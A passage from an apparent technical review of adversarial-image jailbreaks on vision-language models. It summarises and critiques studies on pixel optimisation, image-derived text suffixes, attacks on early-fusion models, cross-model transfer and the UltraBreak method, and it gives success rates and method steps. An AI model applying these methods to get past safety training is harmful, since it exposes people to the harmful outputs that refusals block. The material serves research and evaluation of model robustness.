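The image also worked on requests about disinformation and crime, even though the 66 sentences covered neither. Qi and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by adjusting its input instead of its weights. On this view, the sentences are examples of a general behaviour, and the image pushes the model towards it. MiniGPT-4 was a weak target, since even with an ordinary picture it gave harmful replies to half of the requests about violence. But the attack also worked on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat,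 which had much more safety training. On 1,225 text fragments chosen to provoke toxic continuations, an adversarial image raised the share of toxic outputs from 9% to 52%.

The string in the last row was optimised with the same loss function as the image and occupied as many positions in the model's input. Its search took about 12 times as much computation, but its loss stayed above that of even the image with the tightest limit. This comparison probably understates what text can do. The search used AutoPrompt, because GCG didn't exist yet, and its target was a set of exact sentences, which AutoPrompt is much worse at eliciting than affirmative openings. The string also did as well as the image with the tightest limit on the toxic text fragments, at 55% against 54%. Qi and colleagues warn that better text searches might narrow the gap.

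In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) directly replaced GCG's suffix with an image. They gave each request its own affirmative opening and used PGD to optimise one image on 25 requests, starting from plain grey. They write that the resulting image works on 300 other requests, but the experiments they report used 100. It succeeded on 92% of those, both on MiniGPT-v2 and on a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2. They count any relevant reply as a success, even one that mostly rephrases the request, so the share of useful harmful answers may be lower.

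An image optimised for a single request succeeded only about 77% of the time. On Llama-2, GCG also did worse when it optimised for one request than for several. Since this happens with images too, the jumps between tokens can't be the whole cause. Niu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are closely related, so optimising on several at once helps with each.

They also tried the harder task of finding one set of small pixel changes that would work on any picture in a category, such as firearms. The average success rate on the test requests and pictures was 12% on MiniGPT-4 and 15% on MiniGPT-v2. Qi and colleagues succeeded with small changes to a single picture, so the difficulty probably lies in making the same changes work on many pictures. An image is therefore easy to optimise mainly when the attacker can choose the picture.

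### From an image back to text

If an image can break a language model, the vectors that the image becomes must be what breaks it. Niu and colleagues used this to make text strings without a token search:

1. Attach a vision encoder and a projection to the target language model, leaving the language model's weights unchanged.
2. Use PGD to find an adversarial image for the combined model.
3. Record the vectors that the image turns into before they enter the language model.
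4. For each vector, list the tokens with the most similar embeddings.
5. Pick one token at random from each list to form a string, and repeat this to make a pool of strings.
6. Add the strings to a request one at a time until one works.

Niu and colleagues report 93% success on Llama 2 with a pool of 20 strings, against 84% for GCG, but the comparison isn't fair because GCG had only one string. On its own, the string made of the nearest token at every position succeeded 30% of the time, and a random string from the pool succeeded 33.8% of the time. If five random strings succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would work on 1 − 0.662⁵ ≈ 87% of requests, close to the 86% they measured. The pool therefore beats GCG because it gets more attempts. Liao and Sun showed that GCG also gains a lot from more attempts.

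There was also no test with random strings. Ciosek and colleagues found that one random suffix worked on 8% of requests to Llama-2-7B. Successes surely aren't independent, because some requests are easier than others, but if they were, at least one of 20 random suffixes would work on 81% of requests. So 20 strings from an image should be compared with 20 random strings as well as 20 from GCG.

Niu and colleagues describe their method as almost free because it only requires running the model 20 times, but this leaves out the work of making the image. A follow-up, *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gives a more useful comparison: for each of nine classes of request, the method took 0.37 hours and GCG took 11.2. Even this may omit some work, because Llama 2 already had a matching vision encoder and projection in MiniGPT-4, while for most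 other models the attacker would have to train a projection first.

In the follow-up, the pool's average success rate on new requests from the same class was 85%, compared with 75% for GCG's single string. On requests from the other classes, the averages were 79% and 80%, so GCG did about as well with one string as the image method did with several. The image method may save time, but these experiments don't show that it finds better strings.

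Vectors usually lose much of their effect when researchers replace them with the nearest tokens, so it is also unclear why the conversion to tokens works here. Niu and colleagues argue that the vision encoder learned to match images with text, so its output stays close to real token embeddings. As evidence, they report an average cosine similarity of 5.02 between the image vectors and their nearest tokens, compared with 0.47 for vectors optimised directly. But a cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the first number must be a mistake or a different measure. The explanation could still be right, but this measurement doesn't support it.

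### An image and a suffix together

An attacker who can send both text and an image can optimise them together. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did this on MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues first made an image using the 66 sentences of Qi and colleagues. They then added a 20-token suffix and optimised both to produce affirmative openings for 66 AdvBench requests, updating the image with PGD and, less often, the suffix with GCG. They tested the results on 100 new requests and judged the replies by hand.

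| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| GCG suffix alone | 50% |
| Image alone, derogatory sentences | 64% |
| Image alone, affirmative openings | 83% |
| Image alone, both targets | 89% |
| Image and suffix, affirmative openings | 92% |
| Image and suffix, both targets | 96% |

Adding the suffix to an image with the same targets raised the success rate by seven to nine percentage points. Replacing the derogatory sentences with affirmative openings as targets raised the image's success rate by 19 points, so the choice of target mattered more. Wang and colleagues found that targeting the derogatory sentences made replies more toxic but less likely to follow the request, while targeting the affirmative openings sometimes led to harmless answers.

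GCG's 50% is surprisingly low. Zou and colleagues reported 98% on Vicuna-7B with a shared suffix, and MiniGPT-4 contains the larger Vicuna-13B. The stricter judging may explain part of the difference, but a weak GCG baseline would make images look better by comparison.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the suffix with a second adversarial image, which occupied 32 positions in the model's input, compared with the suffix's 20. Success on the 40 instructions of Qi and colleagues fell in all four categories, including from 96% to 69% on disinformation. The model tended to repeat the affirmative opening or stop after it. The extra positions should have helped if size were what mattered, but MiniGPT-4 learned from single images paired with text, so two images at once may have confused it.

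### Models that turn images into tokens

Some newer models, called early-fusion models, convert images into tokens from a fixed list. Chameleon, a family that Meta released in 2024, encodes each image as 1,024 vectors and replaces every vector with a token. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves all the tokens the same, and a larger change switches one of them to another. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker faces the same problem as with text.

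In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with a *tokenizer shortcut*, a small network that smoothly approximates the conversion. One version, the embedding shortcut, turns each image vector directly into a vector for the language model. The other, the one-hot shortcut, gives each possible token a probability, and the language model receives a blend of token embeddings, as in GBDA. During the attack, the image passes through the shortcut, so the gradient can reach the pixels.

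The one-hot shortcut needed careful tuning. It usually gave one token nearly all the probability, which left almost no gradient for the others. Rando and colleagues therefore used a high temperature to spread the probability. The attack succeeded 13% of the time at a temperature of 1, 71% at 6 and 26% at 10. The target text also had to mention the request, because the attack succeeded at most 19% of the time when the target was only "Sure".

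They tested Chameleon-7B on 80 requests from JailbreakBench, with a separate image or 20-token GCG prefix for each request. With the shortcut still in the model, the images succeeded on 71% of requests with the one-hot version and 70% with the embedding version. GCG succeeded on 64%, six requests fewer than the one-hot version.

The difference in computation was larger. By the paper's estimate, a successful image took a little over a third as much computation as a successful GCG prefix, even though the image attack adjusted about 50 times as many tokens. The estimate counts only the added tokens. Including the request and the target opening would widen the gap, because GCG processes them again in each of its 512 tests per step. However, the estimate also leaves out the computation used to train the shortcut.

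Images also did better when a single image or string had to work for many requests. An image optimised on ten requests through the embedding shortcut succeeded on 73% of the 80 test requests, against 50% for a GCG string optimised on the same ten. Perplexity filters would also have trouble detecting these images. Chameleon predicts image tokens as well as text tokens, so a filter can compute an image's perplexity, but the adversarial images had lower perplexity than ordinary ones.

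These success rates apply to a model that the attacker has modified. When Rando and colleagues removed the shortcut and sent the separately optimised images through the real tokenizer, the success rate fell from 71% to 48% for the one-hot version and from 70% to zero for the embedding version. GCG reached 64% without any modification, so text was the stronger attack on the unmodified model. An attacker who can modify the model could more simply remove the refusal direction, which succeeded on up to 81% of the same requests.

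The drop is good evidence that an image's advantage comes mostly from the smooth gradient path to its pixels. Chameleon's images occupy 1,024 tokens, but once the real tokenizer breaks that path, they do worse than a 20-token text suffix. Better shortcuts might recover some of the loss. Rando and colleagues describe their work as a first attempt on the only open models of this kind at the time.

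## Do adversarial images carry over between models as text does?

To attack a closed VLM with an adversarial image, an attacker would normally make the image on an open model and hope that it transfers. In most experiments, such images have transferred only between models that are almost copies of each other. A method from 2026 does better, although part of its success comes from the wording of the request.

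### A test on more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest test, on over 40 open VLMs. Most belong to Prismatic, a suite of models that combine different language models, vision encoders and training data. The team built 18 more by pairing six language models with three vision set-ups. This let them check whether adversarial images transfer better between models that share a part.

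They optimised each image for 50,000 steps, ten times as many as Qi and colleagues had used. The target replies came from three datasets. AdvBench contained affirmative openings, while the other two contained actual harmful answers, one adapted from conversations in which people had provoked a model and the other generated by language models.

Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to someone with a harmful aim), and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0% to 100%. Their percentages are therefore scores, not shares of replies. For example, 15% corresponds to a rating of 1.6, and 87.5% to 4.5. Gibberish scores low. The researchers also tried two trained classifiers, including HarmBench's, but these often disagreed with their own reading of the replies.

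In attacks on 30 models, one at a time, every image jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 steps. Safety training of the language model didn't affect the speed. Each image also worked on new requests, so it was universal for that model. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. The choice of dataset and starting image didn't matter either.

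Optimizing an image against several models at once didn't help it transfer to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues made one image for each of three groups of eight vision-language models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimization steps as jailbreaking one.

They suggest that the difference may come from how much information an image can hold, which is thousands of times as much as a suffix. An image might therefore exploit a separate weakness in each of the eight models without containing anything that would work on a ninth. A suffix holds much less, so a search on several models may be more likely to find a weakness they share. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why eight models were no harder to break than one.

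### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for the point where transfer begins, using models that differed in only one detail of their training. Four of the models started from the same vision encoder, the same version of Vicuna and the same random weights in the projection. One trained on a single dataset, and the other three trained on that dataset plus more data. An image made on the single-dataset model raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made on.

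They also attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the image on later versions of the same model. The effect shrank as training on the same data continued. After three passes, most of it was gone, and the score was about 40%, against 30% with no attack.

A third test found no transfer. Some developers train the projection first, with the language model frozen, and then train both together. Others skip the first stage. An image made on a one-stage model failed on its two-stage counterpart, although both started from identical weights. The extra stage changes the projection before joint training begins, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that how image vectors enter the language model is critical for transfer.

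Attacking several near-copies at once worked much better than attacking several unrelated models. For each of the nine models, the researchers made images by attacking one, two or eight of its near-copies. Transfer improved with the number of near-copies, and with eight it came close to the highest possible score. No image transferred to the two-stage model, which was again the exception. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed model, but might be able to make some if a company had built its product by lightly fine-tuning a public model.

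Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether transferable images are possible. They used ordinary gradient descent because they lacked the computing resources for more sophisticated attacks, and they say a different optimisation method might have changed the results considerably. They tested open models from 2024 or earlier, mostly with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

### An earlier claim of transfer

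Niu and colleagues had reported the opposite a few months before. They made images on two or three versions of MiniGPT-4 at once and tried them on four other VLMs with 100 new requests. Their headline figures are 59% success on two of the models, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA. These totals include replies that few people would call jailbreaks:

| Target model | Direct harmful answer | Partly answers, partly describes the image | Repeats or rewords the request | Total |
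|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59% | None | None | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 25% | 15% | 19% | 59% |
| InstructBLIP | 6% | 17% | 10% | 33% |
| LLaVA | 28% | None | None | 28% |

InstructBLIP gave a direct harmful answer to only 6% of the requests. The totals also combine the results of two images. On average, a single image succeeded on 42% of requests to mPLUG-Owl2, 30% to MiniGPT-v2, 21% to LLaVA and 19% to InstructBLIP.

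Some of the numbers are inconsistent. On MiniGPT-v2, the two images produced the mixed kind of reply for an average of 1% of requests, so together they could have done so for at most 2%, but the combined figure is 15%. Either the table contains a mistake, or the researchers combined the images in some way other than counting a success with either one.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined these results because they contradicted their own. They say Niu and colleagues counted any reply that didn't begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense would have counted too. The paper by Niu and colleagues describes irrelevant replies as failures, but doesn't explain how they sorted the replies into the three kinds.

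A bigger problem is that Niu and colleagues don't report how often the four models answered the same requests without an adversarial image. Schaeffer and colleagues say the result on LLaVA is about what they see from their own VLMs with no attack. They also tested a request for a fake news article about a politician, which Niu and colleagues' paper prints as an example of a successful transfer. They sent it to LLaVA with no image and got nearly the same reply.

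The starting picture may matter too. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the images began as pictures of harmful objects, such as a grenade, which could prompt a model to talk about weapons. Niu and colleagues describe starting from plain grey in their white-box tests. But one of their categories covers replies that describe "the harmful image content", which a picture that started out grey would be unlikely to have.

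The images may still have had an effect. The 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 is all direct answers, and adding Llama 2 to the source models raised the single-image rate on that model from 49% to 55%. But without knowing how often mPLUG-Owl2 refuses, nobody can tell how much of that the images caused.

### Text and images side by side

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, did measure the baselines. They tested text and image attacks on 11 models with the same 1,445 harmful questions and used Llama-Guard to judge the replies. They made two kinds of adversarial image on the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, one using Qi and colleagues' derogatory sentences and one using affirmative openings.

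| Model | No attack | Image made with derogatory sentences | Image made with affirmative openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (source) | 9.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| CogVLM | 7.0% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Fuyu | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On models other than the source model, the image never raised the rate of harmful replies by as much as three percentage points, and several models gave fewer harmful replies with the image than without it. Removing the limit on how far the pixels could change didn't help. LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, like MiniGPT-4, contain a version of Vicuna, so these results agree with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a shared language model is not enough for an image to carry over.

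GCG suffixes transferred to some open text models. A suffix made on Guanaco raised Vicuna's rate of harmful replies from 11% to 36%, and ChatGLM2's from 9% to 21%. On Llama-2 the rate stayed below 1%, and the best suffix raised GPT-4's only from 0.7% to 2.4%. The advantage of text over images is clear on some open models but very small on the commercial ones. Vicuna and Guanaco are closely related, so the ChatGLM2 result is better evidence of transfer.

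Chen and colleagues think the images failed on GPT-4V because the harmful question was still in plain words, so the model could recognise it. That can't explain the difference between images and text, because a GCG suffix also leaves the question in plain words.

Their baselines also depend heavily on the judge. With no attack, Llama-Guard classified 18% of LLaVA-1.5's replies as harmful, but 74% contained no refusal phrase. For Fuyu, the figures were 9% and 99.9%. Niu and colleagues tested a different version of LLaVA on different requests, so these numbers can't be used to correct their rates. But models of that generation clearly often replied without the expected refusal phrases, even without an attack.

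### Shared inputs and private representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed an explanation for the difference. Two models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, but may represent that input differently internally. An attack that changes the input should therefore affect both models alike, while an attack that changes one model's internal vectors should carry over only if the other model's vectors are arranged in the same way.

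For example, suppose network A represents an input as (2, 1) and outputs three times the first number. Network B stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 2), and outputs three times the second. Both output 6, and their outputs also match on every other input.

- **Changing the input.** Suppose an attacker finds an altered input that A represents as (0, 1). B represents it as (1, 0), and both outputs fall to 0.
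- **Changing the representation.** Suppose the attacker instead subtracts (2, 0) from the vector inside the network. A again has (0, 1) and outputs 0. B has (−1, 2) and still outputs 6.

The general proof has the same structure. The first network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input and w is a list of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the two networks always give the same output, and an altered input does the same damage to both. But when the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation, the outputs become

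$$w\cdot\phi(x) + w\cdot\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad w\cdot\phi(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

The damage is the same only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, and an arbitrary Q won't normally satisfy this.

Gupta and colleagues also calculate what happens if Q is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the best possible δ for the first network. On average, the damage to the second network is zero, because half of all rotations turn the attack into one that pushes the output the wrong way. Its typical size, as a fraction of the damage to the first network, is about

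$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where H is the length of the representation. With 4,096 numbers, a common length in models of seven billion parameters, this is about 1.2%.

In this setting, input attacks transfer perfectly because the networks compute the same function by definition. Real models don't, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models may differ by more than a rotation. So the proof shows that agreement between models isn't enough to make representation attacks transfer. Only experiments can show how well input attacks transfer between real models.

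They first trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds, and looked for changes that would make every copy mistake one class of picture for another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other copies as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. Changes to the vectors at a layer inside the network rarely worked on other copies, though the first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the copies had diverged least there.

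For language models, Gupta and colleagues used *soft prompts*, vectors that the attacker optimises directly and places before the request. These vectors don't have to match real tokens. They optimised 80 of them on one model and tried them on others with embeddings of the same length. The vectors almost never worked on a second model. However, their success on the attacked model varied a lot between runs, and Gupta and colleagues took their figures for text strings from Zou and colleagues instead of running GCG on the same models.

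They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several points, which gave them 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models. The average cosine similarity between two models' internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure, CKA, was above 0.99 for the related models, but it also reached 0.99 for some of the unrelated pairs. A high CKA score therefore doesn't seem to be enough for an attack to transfer.

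Gupta and colleagues tested text transfer between VLMs using 16 models from Prismatic. They ran GCG on two models at a time, with no image in the input, and tried the suffixes on the other 14. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across targets, and seemed higher when the source and target shared a language model. Much of this transfer may be between slightly different versions of one language model. The comparison with images is still informative, because sharing a language model had not helped adversarial images transfer at all.

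To find out where transfer fails for images, the researchers compared how different VLMs represent the same 100 pictures. Just after the projection, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer of the language model, the vectors were very similar again in VLMs with the same language model. When they skipped the vision encoder and projection and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attack transferred. Like the test with one-stage and two-stage training, this suggests that the projection is the obstacle. This attack isn't practical because a user can upload a picture but can't insert vectors after the projection.

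The weakest step in the argument is treating an image as an attack on the representation. Every VLM receives pixels as input in the same form, so by the proof's own definition an adversarial image changes the input. Gupta and colleagues justify their choice by saying that text is the real input of these models and that an image acts more like a disturbance of their activations, but this is an analogy that the proof doesn't establish. The measurements support a simpler claim, that VLMs turn the same pixels into very different vectors, so an image tuned to one projection has little effect through another.

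The account also covers only models that attach a vision encoder to a language model. Rando and colleagues found that adversarial images didn't transfer between versions of Chameleon, which converts images to tokens instead. Gupta and colleagues guess that these versions also represent images too differently for attacks to transfer, but didn't test this.

### Images built to transfer

If an ordinary adversarial image fails on other models because it depends on details of the one it was made on, an attacker could try to keep the search from relying on those details. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) try this in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* with a method called UltraBreak, which makes one image using one source model and changes three parts of the usual attack.

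The first change limits the patterns in the image. At every step, the method rotates the image by up to 15 degrees, resizes it by up to 20% and moves it to a random place on a blank background, so patterns that depend on exact pixel positions stop working. The loss also includes a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth shapes over noise.

The second change relaxes the target. With the usual loss, the model gets no credit for any word other than the exact next word of the target. UltraBreak instead computes the average embedding of the model's predicted next token, weighted by probability, and compares it with the embeddings of the target text:

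$$\mu_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,e(v), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-\cos(\mu_t, \bar{e}_t)\big)$$

Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t, e(v) is its embedding, and T is the length of the target. The vector ē_t is a weighted average of the target's embeddings from position t onwards, with more weight on those closest to the prediction. A reply that starts with a word similar to "Sure" can now score nearly as well as one that starts with "Sure". Cui and colleagues found that this made the loss much smoother, which helps because the random transformations make the loss harder to optimise.

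The third change is to the text. The attack rewords each request to ask for steps and, like some manual jailbreaks, tells the model how to begin its reply. A fair test therefore has to separate the effect of the image from that of the wording.

Cui and colleagues made the image using Qwen2-VL-7B and 50 requests, then tested it on five other open VLMs. The table gives success rates on AdvBench for the four models that they also tested with the text alone. A language model judged whether each reply satisfied the request.

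| Model | Plain request | Reworded request, no image | With an image made without the pattern limits | With the full UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 2% | 36% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 2% | 9% | 30% |

On LLaVA, the wording accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three models, adding the image to the reworded request raised the success rate by 28 to 62 percentage points. The average over the four models rose from 26% to 58%. On the fifth model, Kimi-VL, success rose from 4% with the plain request to 30% with the full attack, but there is no separate figure for the wording.

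The fourth column fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found. Without the limits on its patterns, the image worked on 63% of requests to its source model but added only about four points to the average on the five other models. Older attacks transferred no better. On those five models, images made by Qi and colleagues' method succeeded 6% of the time on average, the same as with no attack, and Wang and colleagues' combination of image and suffix succeeded 5% of the time.

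These rates count successes but don't measure how useful the answers were. A second judge, StrongREJECT, scores replies from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they are. The average score was 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat and 0.79 on LLaVA, but 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V.

With the limits in place, shapes resembling letters appeared in the image. Cui and colleagues suggest that such shapes transfer because most VLMs learn to read text in pictures. If so, this would fit Gupta and colleagues' account, since different models have to interpret writing in an image in the same way. A result from Chen and colleagues also supports this explanation. FigStep, which shows the model a picture of the written request and needs no optimisation, raised the rate of harmful replies from 9% to 35% on Fuyu and from 2% to 15% on Qwen-VL-Chat, although the adversarial images had no effect on either model.

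Model size also affected transfer. UltraBreak generally transferred better from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL than from the 2-billion one, and better to small targets than to large ones. Cui and colleagues expect that larger source models would allow attacks on larger targets. Gupta and colleagues mention that models' internal representations may become more alike as the models grow, which would make images transfer more easily over time. Neither group has tested its idea on large models.

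### Commercial models

UltraBreak's results on commercial models are weaker. Compared with no attack, it raised the success rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being blocked by providers, which helps explain why the models answered so many requests without an attack. Judging by the percentages, the test set had perhaps 50 requests, in which case the rise on Claude 3 Haiku was from three requests to eight.

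They also give no results for the reworded text alone on these models, so some of the increase may not come from the image. On GPT-4.1 nano, Wang and colleagues' older attack reached 38%, almost the same as UltraBreak. All three targets are small, inexpensive models that were no longer new in 2026.

Some stronger claims about commercial models concern a different task, making a VLM misidentify what is in a picture, which Cui and colleagues distinguish from jailbreaking. A 2025 paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but Cui and colleagues classify it as a misidentification attack. Misidentifying an object doesn't require a model to abandon a refusal, so high success on this task doesn't imply that jailbreak images would transfer too. The title of *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) also claims "highly transferable"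 attacks on frontier multimodal models, but the term "adversarial attack" covers both tasks.

Pi, Yang and colleagues report in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection* that their jailbreaks transfer much better than earlier methods to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL. Their attack combines a text suffix with phrases displayed in the image. It chooses the suffix by comparing the target model with an unaligned one to find tokens that safety training has suppressed. It also optimises the wording and appearance of the phrases in the image, so the model receives readable text instead of a pattern of adjusted pixels.
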